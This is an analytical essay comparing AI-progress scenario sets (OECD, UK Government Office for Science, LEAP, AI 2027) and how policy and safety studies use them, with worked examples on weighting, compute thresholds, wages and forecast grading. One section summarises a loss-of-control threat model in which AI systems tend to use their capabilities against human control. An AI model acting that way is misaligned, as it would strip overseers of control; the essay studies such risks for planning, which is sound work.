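Climate researchers argued about this in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions the year before, without saying which were more likely. Its next assessment used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that policymakers couldn't judge how serious the danger was without some idea of the odds. His reasoning, applied to any scenario set, runs roughly as follows:

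1. Some spending pays off in one scenario and loses money in another.
2. Anyone who decides whether to spend the money is therefore betting on which scenario is more likely.
3. If the builders give no probabilities, users will supply their own, often without stating them.
4. The builders know more about the subject than most users do, so they should publish theirs.

Schneider also showed that private guesses could mislead people. If someone treated every scenario and climate model as equally likely and counted how often warming passed a dangerous level, the result would depend heavily on which scenarios and models they included.

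Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the emissions scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. The case against probabilities combines their objections with a common worry among scenario planners:

1. A sound probability needs repeated observations, as in the natural sciences, or a well-tested model.
2. Emissions depend on choices that societies haven't made yet, so neither is available.
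3. Experts can still produce numbers, but these will look better founded than they are.
4. Readers will then plan for the scenario with the highest number and neglect the others, which defeats the purpose of having a set.

The first premise on this list is too strict. People forecast one-off political events with measurable skill, and Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over several years of tournaments. But most tournament questions resolve in much less than five years, so this record is weaker support for probabilities about AI in 2030. The fourth premise concerns how readers behave, so researchers could test it by giving planners the same scenarios with and without probabilities and comparing the plans they write.

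Schneider's second premise also doesn't hold when one policy gives the best result in every scenario, because a planner can then choose it without judging which scenario is more likely. Official scenario sets are meant to help people find policies that come close to being the best in every scenario.

The Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihood is outside the scope of its 2026 scenarios. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that more data or calculated probabilities can't resolve such uncertainty. They can't remove it, but data can still narrow the range, and the office itself rewrote its 2023 scenarios because of new evidence. It also expresses several likelihoods in words, for example that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies are expected to keep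 dominating the most advanced AI.

Hobbs and colleagues give a narrower reason for not assigning probabilities. They say that the future path of AI is too uncertain, and that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of their four scenarios. But a scenario that cannot be ruled out can still be much less likely than another. Their reason justifies keeping all four scenarios, but it supports giving wide probability ranges better than giving no probabilities.

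### How weights can reverse a decision

Suppose a ministry must choose between a large retraining programme now and a small pilot. The following net benefits, in millions of pounds, are invented:

| Policy | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large programme | −50 | 20 | 80 |
| Small pilot | 10 | 20 | −20 |

First, take the LEAP experts' averages of 28%, 49% and 23% as weights, ignoring the problem with the wording. The expected benefits are

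$$\text{Large: } 0.28(-50) + 0.49(20) + 0.23(80) = 14.2$$
$$\text{Pilot: } 0.28(10) + 0.49(20) + 0.23(-20) = 8.0$$

The large programme has the higher expected benefit. Lowering the weight on rapid progress to the superforecasters' 14% and, for illustration, moving the nine points to slow progress reduces the large programme's expected benefit to 2.5 million and raises the pilot's to 10.7 million. A nine-point difference between two well-informed groups is therefore enough to switch the decision to the pilot.

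The ministry can still choose between the two policies without exact weights. They do equally well with moderate progress, so the choice depends only on the other two scenarios. The large programme does 100 million better than the pilot with rapid progress and 60 million worse with slow progress. It is therefore better if rapid progress is more than 0.6 times as likely as slow progress. Officials can focus their debate on that ratio, which is 0.82 with the first weights and 0.38 with the second.

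Rules that use no probabilities don't settle the choice either. A ministry that wants the least bad worst case would choose the pilot, which loses at most 20 million, while the large programme could lose 50 million. A ministry that wants to limit its regret, the gap between its result and the best it could have had, would choose the large programme, because its greatest regret is 60 million, compared with 100 million for the pilot.

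A third option might make the weights matter less. Suppose the ministry can design a pilot that expands quickly if AI starts to displace workers, with benefits of 0, 18 and 50 million in the three scenarios. Its expected benefit is 20.3 million with the first weights and 15.8 million with the second, so it beats both original policies either way. It would still lose to the small pilot if slow progress were nearly certain, so the ministry should choose it only if it believes that slow progress is not nearly certain.

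## How safety and policy studies use the sets

### Risk assessment

The hypothetical retraining decision depended on weights, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used the four OECD scenarios without weighting them. It assesses the risks of the most capable AI systems, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

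Each scenario appears there with the conditions that would bring it about. "Progress Slows", for example, follows if reasoning models generalise less well than developers hope and weaker returns make investors hold back. The set gave the assessment a defined range of outcomes for 2030. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policies, but they call contingency planning across several scenarios essential because they have little evidence to narrow that range. A government that planned for only one could miss fast progress, or overreact to advances that have little practical effect. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the same range in its summary, *International AI safety report 2026*.

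The OECD team and the assessment team worked together on this material. The people the OECD interviewed for its scenarios included Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the assessment, and Stuart Russell, who advised on it. The two documents are therefore not independent evidence that all four scenarios are plausible.

The scenarios have much less influence on the discussion of particular risks. The sections on loss of control and on jobs describe what would make each risk worse, but not in which scenario that would happen. The table below matches these factors to scenarios. The matches are inferred from the descriptions, and Bengio and colleagues did not publish them.

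| Scenario | Long-term autonomy, one requirement for loss of control | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Missing, because systems lose coherence on long tasks | Milder, with more time to adapt |
| Progress Slows | Partial, because systems can correct errors on longer tasks | Milder if adoption is slow too |
| Progress Continues | Largely present within objectives that people set | Faster disruption |
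| Progress Accelerates | Present, because systems pursue and revise broad goals | Possibly large falls in wages and employment |

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for it. The systems must be capable enough, they must tend to use their capabilities against human control, and people must deploy them where they can do harm. The OECD scenarios cover only the first condition, capability. Two governments could both expect the "Progress Continues" scenario and face very different risks if one lets AI agents run its energy grid and the other doesn't.

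In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents couldn't yet work alone long enough to meet the first condition. They cited a 50% time horizon for software of about 2.5 hours, whereas METR's figure for that month was 12 hours. Their judgement therefore describes the systems of 2025 better than those available when they published it.

Some risks don't depend on which scenario occurs. Criminals already use cloned voices to trick people into transferring money, and they would keep those tools if progress stalled. A government can act on such risks without deciding which scenario is more likely.

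The assessment includes some probabilities, but not for the scenarios. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot survey about whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Tasks of that length are typical of "Progress Continues", so a government that sees this scenario arriving has reason to take "Progress Accelerates" more seriously.

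### Policy stress tests

The Government Office for Science publishes instructions with its 2026 scenarios and recommends three exercises.

In a stress test, a team examines how a proposed policy would fare in all five scenarios. For each scenario, it records what would help or block the policy, who would gain or lose, and what to start, stop or change now. It can then prioritize actions that help in several scenarios.

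In backcasting, officials describe the future they want, work backwards from 2030 to find the steps that would lead to it, and separate the steps the UK controls from those it can only influence.

The third exercise adds a shock, which can be a failed policy, a broken trend or an unexpected event. In the office's example of a failed policy, agreed safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in every use. In its example of a broken trend, the big technology companies fall behind the leading developers and don't catch up. Its unexpected event is a worldwide agreement on safety standards for the industry, which would be welcome but would still require a new plan from a department that had planned for rivalry.

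The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to test its strategies for health and care in England. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, rather than treating capability as an uncertainty, and examined what that would mean under different conditions for access, security, adoption and global cooperation. For example, it changed the question about cooperation to whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it from abroad.

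The department kept "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and extended each further into the future to create more extreme conditions. It compared their effects on the health and care systems, patients' experience, staff and equity. Officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people in the AI sector and others to check whether the scenarios were credible and complete. The office's list of interviewees does not include patients, although the study covered their experience.

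The department's reason for dropping "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" was that its strategic question isn't whether advanced AI will exist. It wanted to know how the UK would deploy and govern such AI, and how the country would gain from it. That is a good reason to hold capability fixed. But the two slower scenarios also contain most of the set's variation in adoption, as the office's scores show:

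| Uncertainty | Range in all five scenarios | Range in the three kept |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 1–5 | 1–3 |
| Security | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Adoption | 1–5 | 4–5 |
| Global cooperation | 1–5 | 1–5 |

The department therefore set out to study adoption using three scenarios that all assume high adoption. The lack of a low-adoption scenario matters particularly in health. Public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare in "Slow Burn", and cultural expectations do the same in "Open Frontier". In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI has already improved diagnosis and treatment for many people. A plan that depends on patients and doctors accepting AI could succeed in all three of the department's scenarios but fail in practice if they don't accept it.

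The narrower range for access removes another useful test. "Open Frontier" includes cheap open-weight models and reliance on Chinese systems, both of which are relevant to the department's question about whether to build or buy. AI company valuations also fall in 2028 in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", which would test how the health service copes if a supplier fails.

AI can be adopted slowly even when its capabilities advance quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that AI tools that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training. In "Transformation Economy", AI can do most remote work from 2029, so a delay of that length would put widespread clinical use between 2032 and 2034. The department could have kept its assumption about capability and used its longer time frame to study such a delay.

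The office's account of the case describes the method and shows how the scenario set changed the questions officials asked. It doesn't report the department's conclusions or whether any policy changed.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models face extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 set a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028.

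Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast the total compute for AI would grow. Data on past training runs suggested 6.3-fold a year, while the compute forecast behind *AI 2027* suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, for a growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They called this weighting subjective and tried three others. They then set aside 30–40% of the compute for training models that developers release, and divided it among models of different sizes roughly as it was divided in 2017–2023.

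The table shows median counts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The growth rates follow from the weights.

| Weight on the 6.3-fold rate | Growth a year | Above $10^{25}$, end of 2026 | Above $10^{25}$, end of 2028 | Above $10^{26}$, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7-fold | 71 (45–109) | 150 (88–268) | 64 (34–123) |
| 25% (main case) | 4.1-fold | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
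| 33% | 4.4-fold | 84 (54–128) | 178 (106–305) | 87 (50–152) |
| 50% | 4.9-fold | 90 (59–146) | 195 (115–363) | 101 (58–189) |

*AI 2027* is known for its fast timelines, but using its compute forecast here lowers the count of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP. Four years of growth at the highest rate produce about three times as much compute as four years at the lowest, but only 30% more of these models.

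A simplified version of the calculation shows why. In the main case, a model size ten times larger receives about ten times as much of the total compute, so there are about as many models between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP as between $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$. Let $M$ be the size of the year's largest model, $T$ the threshold, and $s$ the share of the year's training compute that the largest model uses. The number of new models above the threshold is then

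$$N = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{M}{T}.$$

Kumar and Manning vary $s$ from 5% to 50%, with a middle value of about 16%. If $M$ grows 4.1-fold a year and $T$ stays fixed, $N$ rises by $\ln(4.1)/0.16$, or about nine models, each year. Their full simulation closely matches this result, with median yearly additions of 22, 32, 40 and 48 models from 2025 to 2028. The total above a fixed threshold therefore grows by more each year, though more slowly than compute.

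The largest run's share of compute, $s$, affects the number of models more than growth does. If that share is 5% instead of 50%, the formula gives ten times as many models, because many developers can then do large runs. The number of smaller models is also uncertain, because Kumar and Manning worked from a database of notable models, which leaves out many less prominent ones. When they gave smaller models a much larger share of compute to allow for this, the median count above $10^{25}$ FLOP by 2028 rose from 165 to 359.

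A regulator with a fixed threshold must therefore oversee more models each year, lighten the rules for the less risky ones, or take some out of scope. The EU's AI Office has the power to change its threshold. Regulators could also tie the threshold to the largest existing model. A threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest would keep $M/T$ at 10, for which the formula gives about 14 new models a year and the simulation gives medians of 14 to 16.

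However, once the largest model reached $10^{27}$ FLOP, the moving threshold would exempt a new model of $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is as large as the largest model of 2023. This exemption makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else's defences, but not if it comes from what a model of that size can do.

The projected counts aren't the same as the number of models the EU will regulate. Some models may be available only in China, for example, while companies that modify an existing model may face duties of their own.

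The model's match with past data is weak evidence that it is accurate. Its 90% ranges contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning used data from those years to build it. In April 2025 they counted about 30 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, up from 24 at the end of 2024. At that pace there would be about 45 by the end of 2025, which matches their median forecast.

The median projection is two models above $10^{27}$ FLOP by the end of 2026, with a range of zero to five. In November 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, was about half the $10^{27}$ threshold. The count of known models above that threshold was therefore zero, the bottom of the range, although developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it. The number of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP need not be lower than projected, because the compute may have gone into several medium-sized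 runs.

### Wages on the way to general AI

In economics, a scenario set can show which assumption drives a result. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) asked what happens to wages as AI approaches the ability to do every task people can do. They divided work into small tasks of differing complexity, and their preferred measure of complexity was the compute a machine needs to perform the task. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks.

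The four scenarios differ mainly in how complex human tasks get:

| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Full automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit, with many very complex tasks | Never | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Limited | Within 20 years | Collapse as full automation nears |
| Aggressive AGI | Limited, with fewer very complex tasks | Within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
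| Early burst of automation | Many easy tasks, then a long tail of hard ones | Never | Collapse, then recover |

The dates for the two AGI scenarios come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Output in these scenarios grows roughly ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario, but wages still collapse. A small version of the model can show why.

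Let $\Phi$ be the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the amount of capital (including computers) and $L$ the amount of labour. Every task is necessary, and having more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. At first, people do only the tasks that machines can't, so their labour is scarce and valuable. Once $\Phi$ passes $K/(K+L)$, there are more workers than those tasks need. Some must compete directly with machines, and the wage falls to what an equivalent unit of capital earns. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is one half, then output $Y$ and the wage $w$ up to that point are

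$$Y = \frac{1}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2/L}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{(1-\Phi)\,Y}{L}\right)^2.$$

The next table sets $L$ to 1 and compares two illustrative amounts of capital.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with $K = 3$ | Wage with $K = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation first raises wages by making the economy more productive, then lowers them by making labour less scarce. More capital postpones the fall, and at 75% automation it raises the wage from 1 to 4, so wages recover after the early burst of automation as investment catches up. At full automation, extra capital no longer raises wages because no tasks remain that only people can do.

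The wage result therefore depends on whether the complexity of human work has a limit. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) restates this, naming the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between the scenarios. Economists who agree on how fast AI improves could still disagree about whether wages will rise or collapse.

The argument for a limit on how complex human tasks can be is that the brain has finite computing power. One objection is that technology keeps creating new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old mental functions. For example, writing instructions for an AI system requires someone to define a goal, read the output and judge it, all of which people did before. If that is right, new kinds of work won't protect wages once machines can perform each function.

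A stronger objection is that people may want humans to do some jobs even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh give judges and priests as examples, and find that enough work of this kind would keep wages growing. They also find that deliberately slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, but the economy would lose an ever larger share of its potential output.

Current employment figures can't yet show whether full automation lies ahead. Bengio and colleagues report that studies in Denmark and the US found no link between AI and overall employment, although several others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In the small model, wages rise with automation at first whether or not full automation follows, so steady wages today would be consistent with both.

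### Scenarios read as predictions

The researchers and officials in these four cases kept their conclusions conditional on the scenarios, but other users have not. In *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news report on the June scenarios, Global Government Forum wrote that the government "expects" a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. But the Government Office for Science had said its paper was not a statement of policy and had warned against reading the paper's common themes as predictions.

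The office is partly to blame, because it had used the word "expected" itself. The finding doesn't hold in every scenario in its set, since many companies and countries compete at the frontier in "Open Frontier". An official who believed the news report might drop that scenario from a stress test. The journalist made the error despite quoting the chief scientific adviser's statement that the scenarios are not predictions.

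The people who build a set can make a similar mistake. The Centre for Future Generations followed its scenarios with an analysis with the heading "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", and wrote that it saw rapid transformation "across our scenarios", whatever level of AI capability they assumed. But its staff had chosen the scenarios partly for their relevance to policy and had left out some calmer futures that they considered plausible, so the frequency of disruption in the set does not show how likely disruption is.

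The analysis also cites events outside the scenarios. Duolingo, a language-learning company, required teams to show that AI couldn't do a job before hiring a person, and AI systems outperformed doctors in a study of medical diagnosis. The claim that disruption is likely has to rest on real evidence like this.

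## Comparing the sets with each other and with what happened

Agreement between different scenario sets can mislead if the builders shared advisers and data. The table puts the four main sets side by side.

| | OECD | UK office, 2026 | LEAP | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence cut-off | October 2025 | Not stated; latest figures from 2026 | Not stated; first answers in summer 2025 | Not stated; published April 2025 |
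| Target year | 2030 | 2030 | End of 2030 | 2027 |
| Slowest case | Plateau near the 2025 level | Slower progress, to a level well above 2026 | AI does about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs | The "slowdown" ending, which has the same pace as the other until they split |
| Fastest case | AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work; one variant is superintelligence | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No human freelancer outperforms AI | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 |
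| Capability measure | Nine scales from 1 to 5, and task length | One score from 1 to 5, and a description | Lists of jobs, with conditions on cost and reliability | Milestones in automating AI research, and dated figures |
| Probabilities | None | None | Expected shares of a panel vote | None for the story; its models gave ranges of dates |

*AI 2027* fits the table badly because it follows a single path until it splits into two endings, and it finishes three years before the others. It is also far more extreme than most expert opinion. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders say about imminent superintelligence.

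### The same word for different futures

The OECD set includes a plateau, unlike the UK set. In the OECD's slowest scenario, "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. In the UK set, the Government Office for Science gives its lowest capability score to systems that write nearly all code, and its first key finding is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". If progress stopped at the level of mid-2026, AI in 2030 would resemble that in "Progress Stalls" but would be less capable than in any UK scenario.

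The slowdown in "slows" also begins at different times, after 2025 for the OECD and after 2028 for the UK office, so the UK version allows about three more years of fast progress. The table shows what each label means for software work in 2030, using 50% horizons for the OECD.

| Label | OECD | UK office | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 days | Tasks that take days, where a computer can check the answer | About half of eight-hour jobs |
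| Middle | 24 days | Tasks that take a month or longer | Almost all jobs of up to five days |
| Fast | Over a month | Goals over any length of time | Better than every human freelancer |

LEAP's middle scenario is less demanding than the other two. Its five working days are 40 hours, and "almost all" implies high reliability, so the OECD's 80% horizons are the closest comparison. Those horizons are 12 hours in "Progress Slows" and 135 hours in "Progress Continues", so LEAP's moderate scenario falls between them. Using the panel's 49% for moderate progress as the probability of "Progress Continues" therefore applies it to tasks more than three times as long as those in LEAP's scenario.

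The meaning of "continues" depends on which trend is used. The UK office's evidence annex states that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. But its introduction reports a rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months.

From 12 hours, the horizon needs 3.8 more doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. It would reach that in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months, or in early 2027 if it doubles every three. The office's middle trajectory has AI doing month-long tasks in 2030, which the office calls a continuation of current trends. For software, that is a slowdown from either rate. The office could reply that its descriptions cover much more than software and don't extrapolate any one benchmark. In that case the label is a judgement about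 AI progress in general, and nobody can check it against METR's chart.

### How independent the sets are

Despite these differences, the OECD and UK sets share some wording. The OECD's "Progress Accelerates" scenario and the UK office's fastest trajectory both describe robots that can handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". In the middle case of each set, people give high-level direction, and AI works within those bounds "towards a given objective".

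The two sets also have contributors in common. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD scenarios and advised the UK office. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to produce the UK set, and one of its staff, Luke Cargan, was on the project team. For the OECD set, Hobbs and colleagues interviewed another of the institute's staff, Jonas Sandbrink, and they also thank the UK's delegation for its contribution.

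Both teams rely on METR's time horizons, and the other two projects do to some extent. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original simulation used them to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. The project defines this as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give it up.

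The institute that runs LEAP asks its panel to forecast METR's measurements. The two organisations also jointly surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), asking what would happen if AI sped up its own development.

A simple formula shows how much shared sources can matter. Suppose $k$ teams each estimate the same quantity, such as the year in which AI completes month-long tasks. Their errors are equally large, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

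$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. If $\rho$ is 0.5 (an invented value), three teams are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of extra teams is ever worth more than two. If METR's tasks overstate progress because a computer can check the answers, for example, every team that relies on them will tend to err in the same direction.

The overlap is reasonable, because few people know this subject well and governments can compare plans more easily when their scenarios are similar. But it means that agreement between the UK and OECD fast cases should count as little more than one judgement. Their disagreement over a plateau is more informative, because the teams reached different conclusions despite sharing so much. One likely cause is that the UK office had several more months of evidence to draw on.

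### The OECD curves after nine months

Hobbs and colleagues publish projections for mid-2030, but their rules also imply values for earlier dates. They start from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. Under "Progress Continues", the horizon doubles $9/7$ times in the nine months to May 2026, reaching $26 \times 2^{9/7}$, or about 63 minutes. The other rules give nearly the same value.

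| Scenario | 80% horizon in May 2026 | When the curve reaches 3 h 6 min |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 52 minutes | Never |
| Progress Slows | 62 minutes | October 2027 |
| Progress Continues | 63 minutes | April 2027 |
| Progress Accelerates | 64 minutes | February 2027 |

The last column uses an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which the Forecasting Research Institute reports for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is about three times the value on any of the curves. Going from 26 minutes to 186 minutes takes 2.8 doublings, or one every 3.2 months.

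A faster steady trend would explain this result as well as an accelerating one, so the result doesn't show that "Progress Accelerates" is coming true. After nine months the curves for slowing, continuing and accelerating progress are only about two minutes apart, too close for any measurement to distinguish. All three fall short because they assume a first doubling of seven months.

The 50% horizons show the same pattern. In "Progress Stalls", software systems level off at about 4 hours and remain there in 2030. METR's estimate for February 2026, the month the OECD published its scenarios, was 12 hours. Even the lower bound of the confidence interval, 5 hours, was above the plateau.

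The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because METR moved to its larger task suite between the two measurements, which can shift a measured horizon by itself. The shift would have to be large to close the gap. If the new suite had raised GPT-5's horizon by half, the "Progress Continues" curve would still have reached only about 95 minutes in May 2026.

The suite also has few long tasks. If Mythos Preview's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. METR calls its measurements unreliable beyond that length. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so uncertainty about the longest tasks affects the 80% figure too.

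More recent evidence still points to fast progress. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, close to the 3.2 months calculated above. At that rate, GPT-5's 26 minutes would have grown to about 2 hours 27 minutes by May 2026, more than double the figure on the OECD's fastest curve.

The comparisons so far use software tasks that are mostly easy to check, and the results differ for work inside companies. The rough estimate from OpenAI's own research tasks put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes in October 2026, well below even the 52 minutes in "Progress Stalls". That estimate is weak, but the OECD curves look too slow compared with METR's tests and too fast compared with OpenAI's work, so how a planner judges them depends on which of the two matters more to that planner.

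Hobbs and colleagues cite a broader test, which covers precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, including industrial engineering and nursing. Expert graders judged the best AI output at least as good as the human's 47.6% of the time. Repeating the test with new models would show whether progress outside software is also ahead of the scenarios, although its instructions are clearer than those in most jobs.

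The early gap matters most for the slow scenarios. Restarting the OECD's rules from 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, with a first doubling of seven months, raises the projected 80% horizon for mid-2030 from 52 minutes to about 6 hours in "Progress Stalls", from 12 hours to 62 hours in "Progress Slows", and from 135 hours to about 400 hours in "Progress Continues". Planners who used "Progress Stalls" as their cautious assumption about software need to replace the 52-minute figure, and the change is smaller for planners who used the longer horizons.

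### The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how far METR's time horizon would rise by the end of the year. The question is easier to score than a scenario because it covers one quantity and one date.

The OECD curves were too low. For the end of 2026, they give 80% time horizons of 103 minutes in "Progress Slows", 127 in "Progress Continues" and 143 in "Progress Accelerates". Mythos Preview had already exceeded all three in May.

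The doubling time makes a large difference even over seven months. Starting from 3 hours 6 minutes at the end of May, the 80% horizon would reach about 6 hours in that time if the doubling time returned to seven months, and about 14 hours if it stayed at 3.2 months. A panellist who forecasts 6 hours is therefore predicting a marked slowdown, although 6 hours would still be a record.

However, a correct forecast would provide little evidence about 2030, because steady growth and gradually accelerating growth are hard to tell apart over seven months, as the OECD curves show. The panel's answers can show whether its members understand the current pace, but not whether that pace will last.

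### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, so its creators could check them early. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

A grade of 1 means a measure kept pace with the story, and a grade of 0.5 means it moved half as fast. Suppose a test score in the story rises steadily from 40 to 80 in ten months. If the real score is 60 after ten months, it took ten months to make the gain that takes five in the story, so the grade is 0.5.

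The overall result depends on how one combines the grades. The LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives totals of 58–66% when averaging over categories of prediction, 75% when averaging over individual predictions, and a median of 84%. The graders consider the 75% and 84% figures less informative.

An average over predictions can differ from an average over categories when one category contains many predictions. Suppose six predictions in one category each have a grade of 90%, and two other categories have one prediction each, with grades of 17% and 80%. The average over the eight predictions is about 80%, but the average over the three categories is 62%. Both averages are valid, but averaging by category stops a group of similar benchmarks from dominating the result, while giving a single doubtful measurement as much weight as six good ones combined.

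The choice of grade can move the main event in *AI 2027* by more than a year. In that scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The table shows when that period would start and end if the time from April 2025 were stretched according to each grade.

| Pace compared with the story | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
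| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The 65% row matches the graders' range of late 2027 to mid-2029, which they don't treat as their forecast. They expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would delay these dates, although AI's contribution to research could offset some of the delay.

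That contribution is the hardest part to grade. Coding uplift, the amount by which AI tools speed up programming, received a grade of only 17%. The AI Futures Project said in a blog reply to readers that it had overestimated early-2025 uplift because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Its later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

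Suppose, as an invented example, that the story has uplift rise from 10% to 30%, but the graders later conclude that it rose from 0% to 12%. Uplift gained 2 of the expected 20 percentage points if measured from the story's starting point, for a grade of 10%, but 12 if measured from the corrected starting point, for a grade of 60%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders attributes the actual low grade mostly to a change of mind about the level of uplift rather than its rate of growth.

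Trials have found different effects of AI assistants on developers' speed. Hobbs and colleagues cite a group of trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which AI assistants helped developers complete tasks 26% faster. In the METR trial, developers using AI took about 20% longer but believed they had worked faster, so self-reports are poor evidence. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that individual estimates of the speed-up from Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%.

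Grading *AI 2027* against 2025 data is a limited test of its central claim that progress will become rapid as AI takes over AI research, mostly after 2025. Benchmark scores from 2025 show how fast AI approached that stage, but not how much progress would accelerate once it got there. Uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research, is the measure closest to the claim, but it has the least reliable data.

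Revenue and company valuations together received 80%, compared with 65% overall. According to the comment on Second Thoughts, revenue alone was ahead of the scenario, and its lead had grown since the grading. The AI Futures Project's later update reports slightly earlier expected dates and somewhat more confidence in its model. The 65% grade therefore describes 2025 and shouldn't be used to measure the current pace.

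The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, which gave it an incentive to be generous, but it chose the averaging method that gave the lower score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also checks forecasts for that year, using a survey by the AI Digest. The AI Futures Project helped write that analysis too, and the survey was partly meant to track the "AI 2027 worldview". The predictions are public, so an outside group could repeat both checks.

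According to the checks, events ran ahead of the OECD set but behind *AI 2027*. The results differ because *AI 2027* projected much faster progress and because its grade covers many measures besides time horizons. Someone who read only one of these checks could easily conclude that AI progress in general was surprisingly fast, or surprisingly slow.

### Whether something that is "not a prediction" can fail

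The OECD and the UK office both say that their scenarios aren't predictions, which is a fair defence of any single scenario. If AI in 2030 is far from superhuman, it won't follow that Hobbs and colleagues were wrong to include "Progress Accelerates", just as a dry day doesn't show that a 30% chance of rain was wrong. A critic would have to argue that the evidence available in October 2025 already ruled the scenario out.

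The defence is weaker for the set as a whole. Hobbs and colleagues tell policymakers to consider the full range of trajectories, which is useful advice only if the real outcome probably falls within the range they describe. They say that their scenarios aren't exhaustive, and that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. But a ministry that tested its plans only against these four scenarios would still be unprepared for an outcome outside them.

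Some results would clearly fall outside the scenarios. The OECD gives ranges for seven kinds of task, and for six of them the fastest scenario is "more than one month", so no result could be too high. The exception is autonomous driving, which ranges from 3 hours to one day without human intervention, so a car that could drive for a week would fall outside the range. The result most clearly outside the UK set would be a plateau at the 2026 level.

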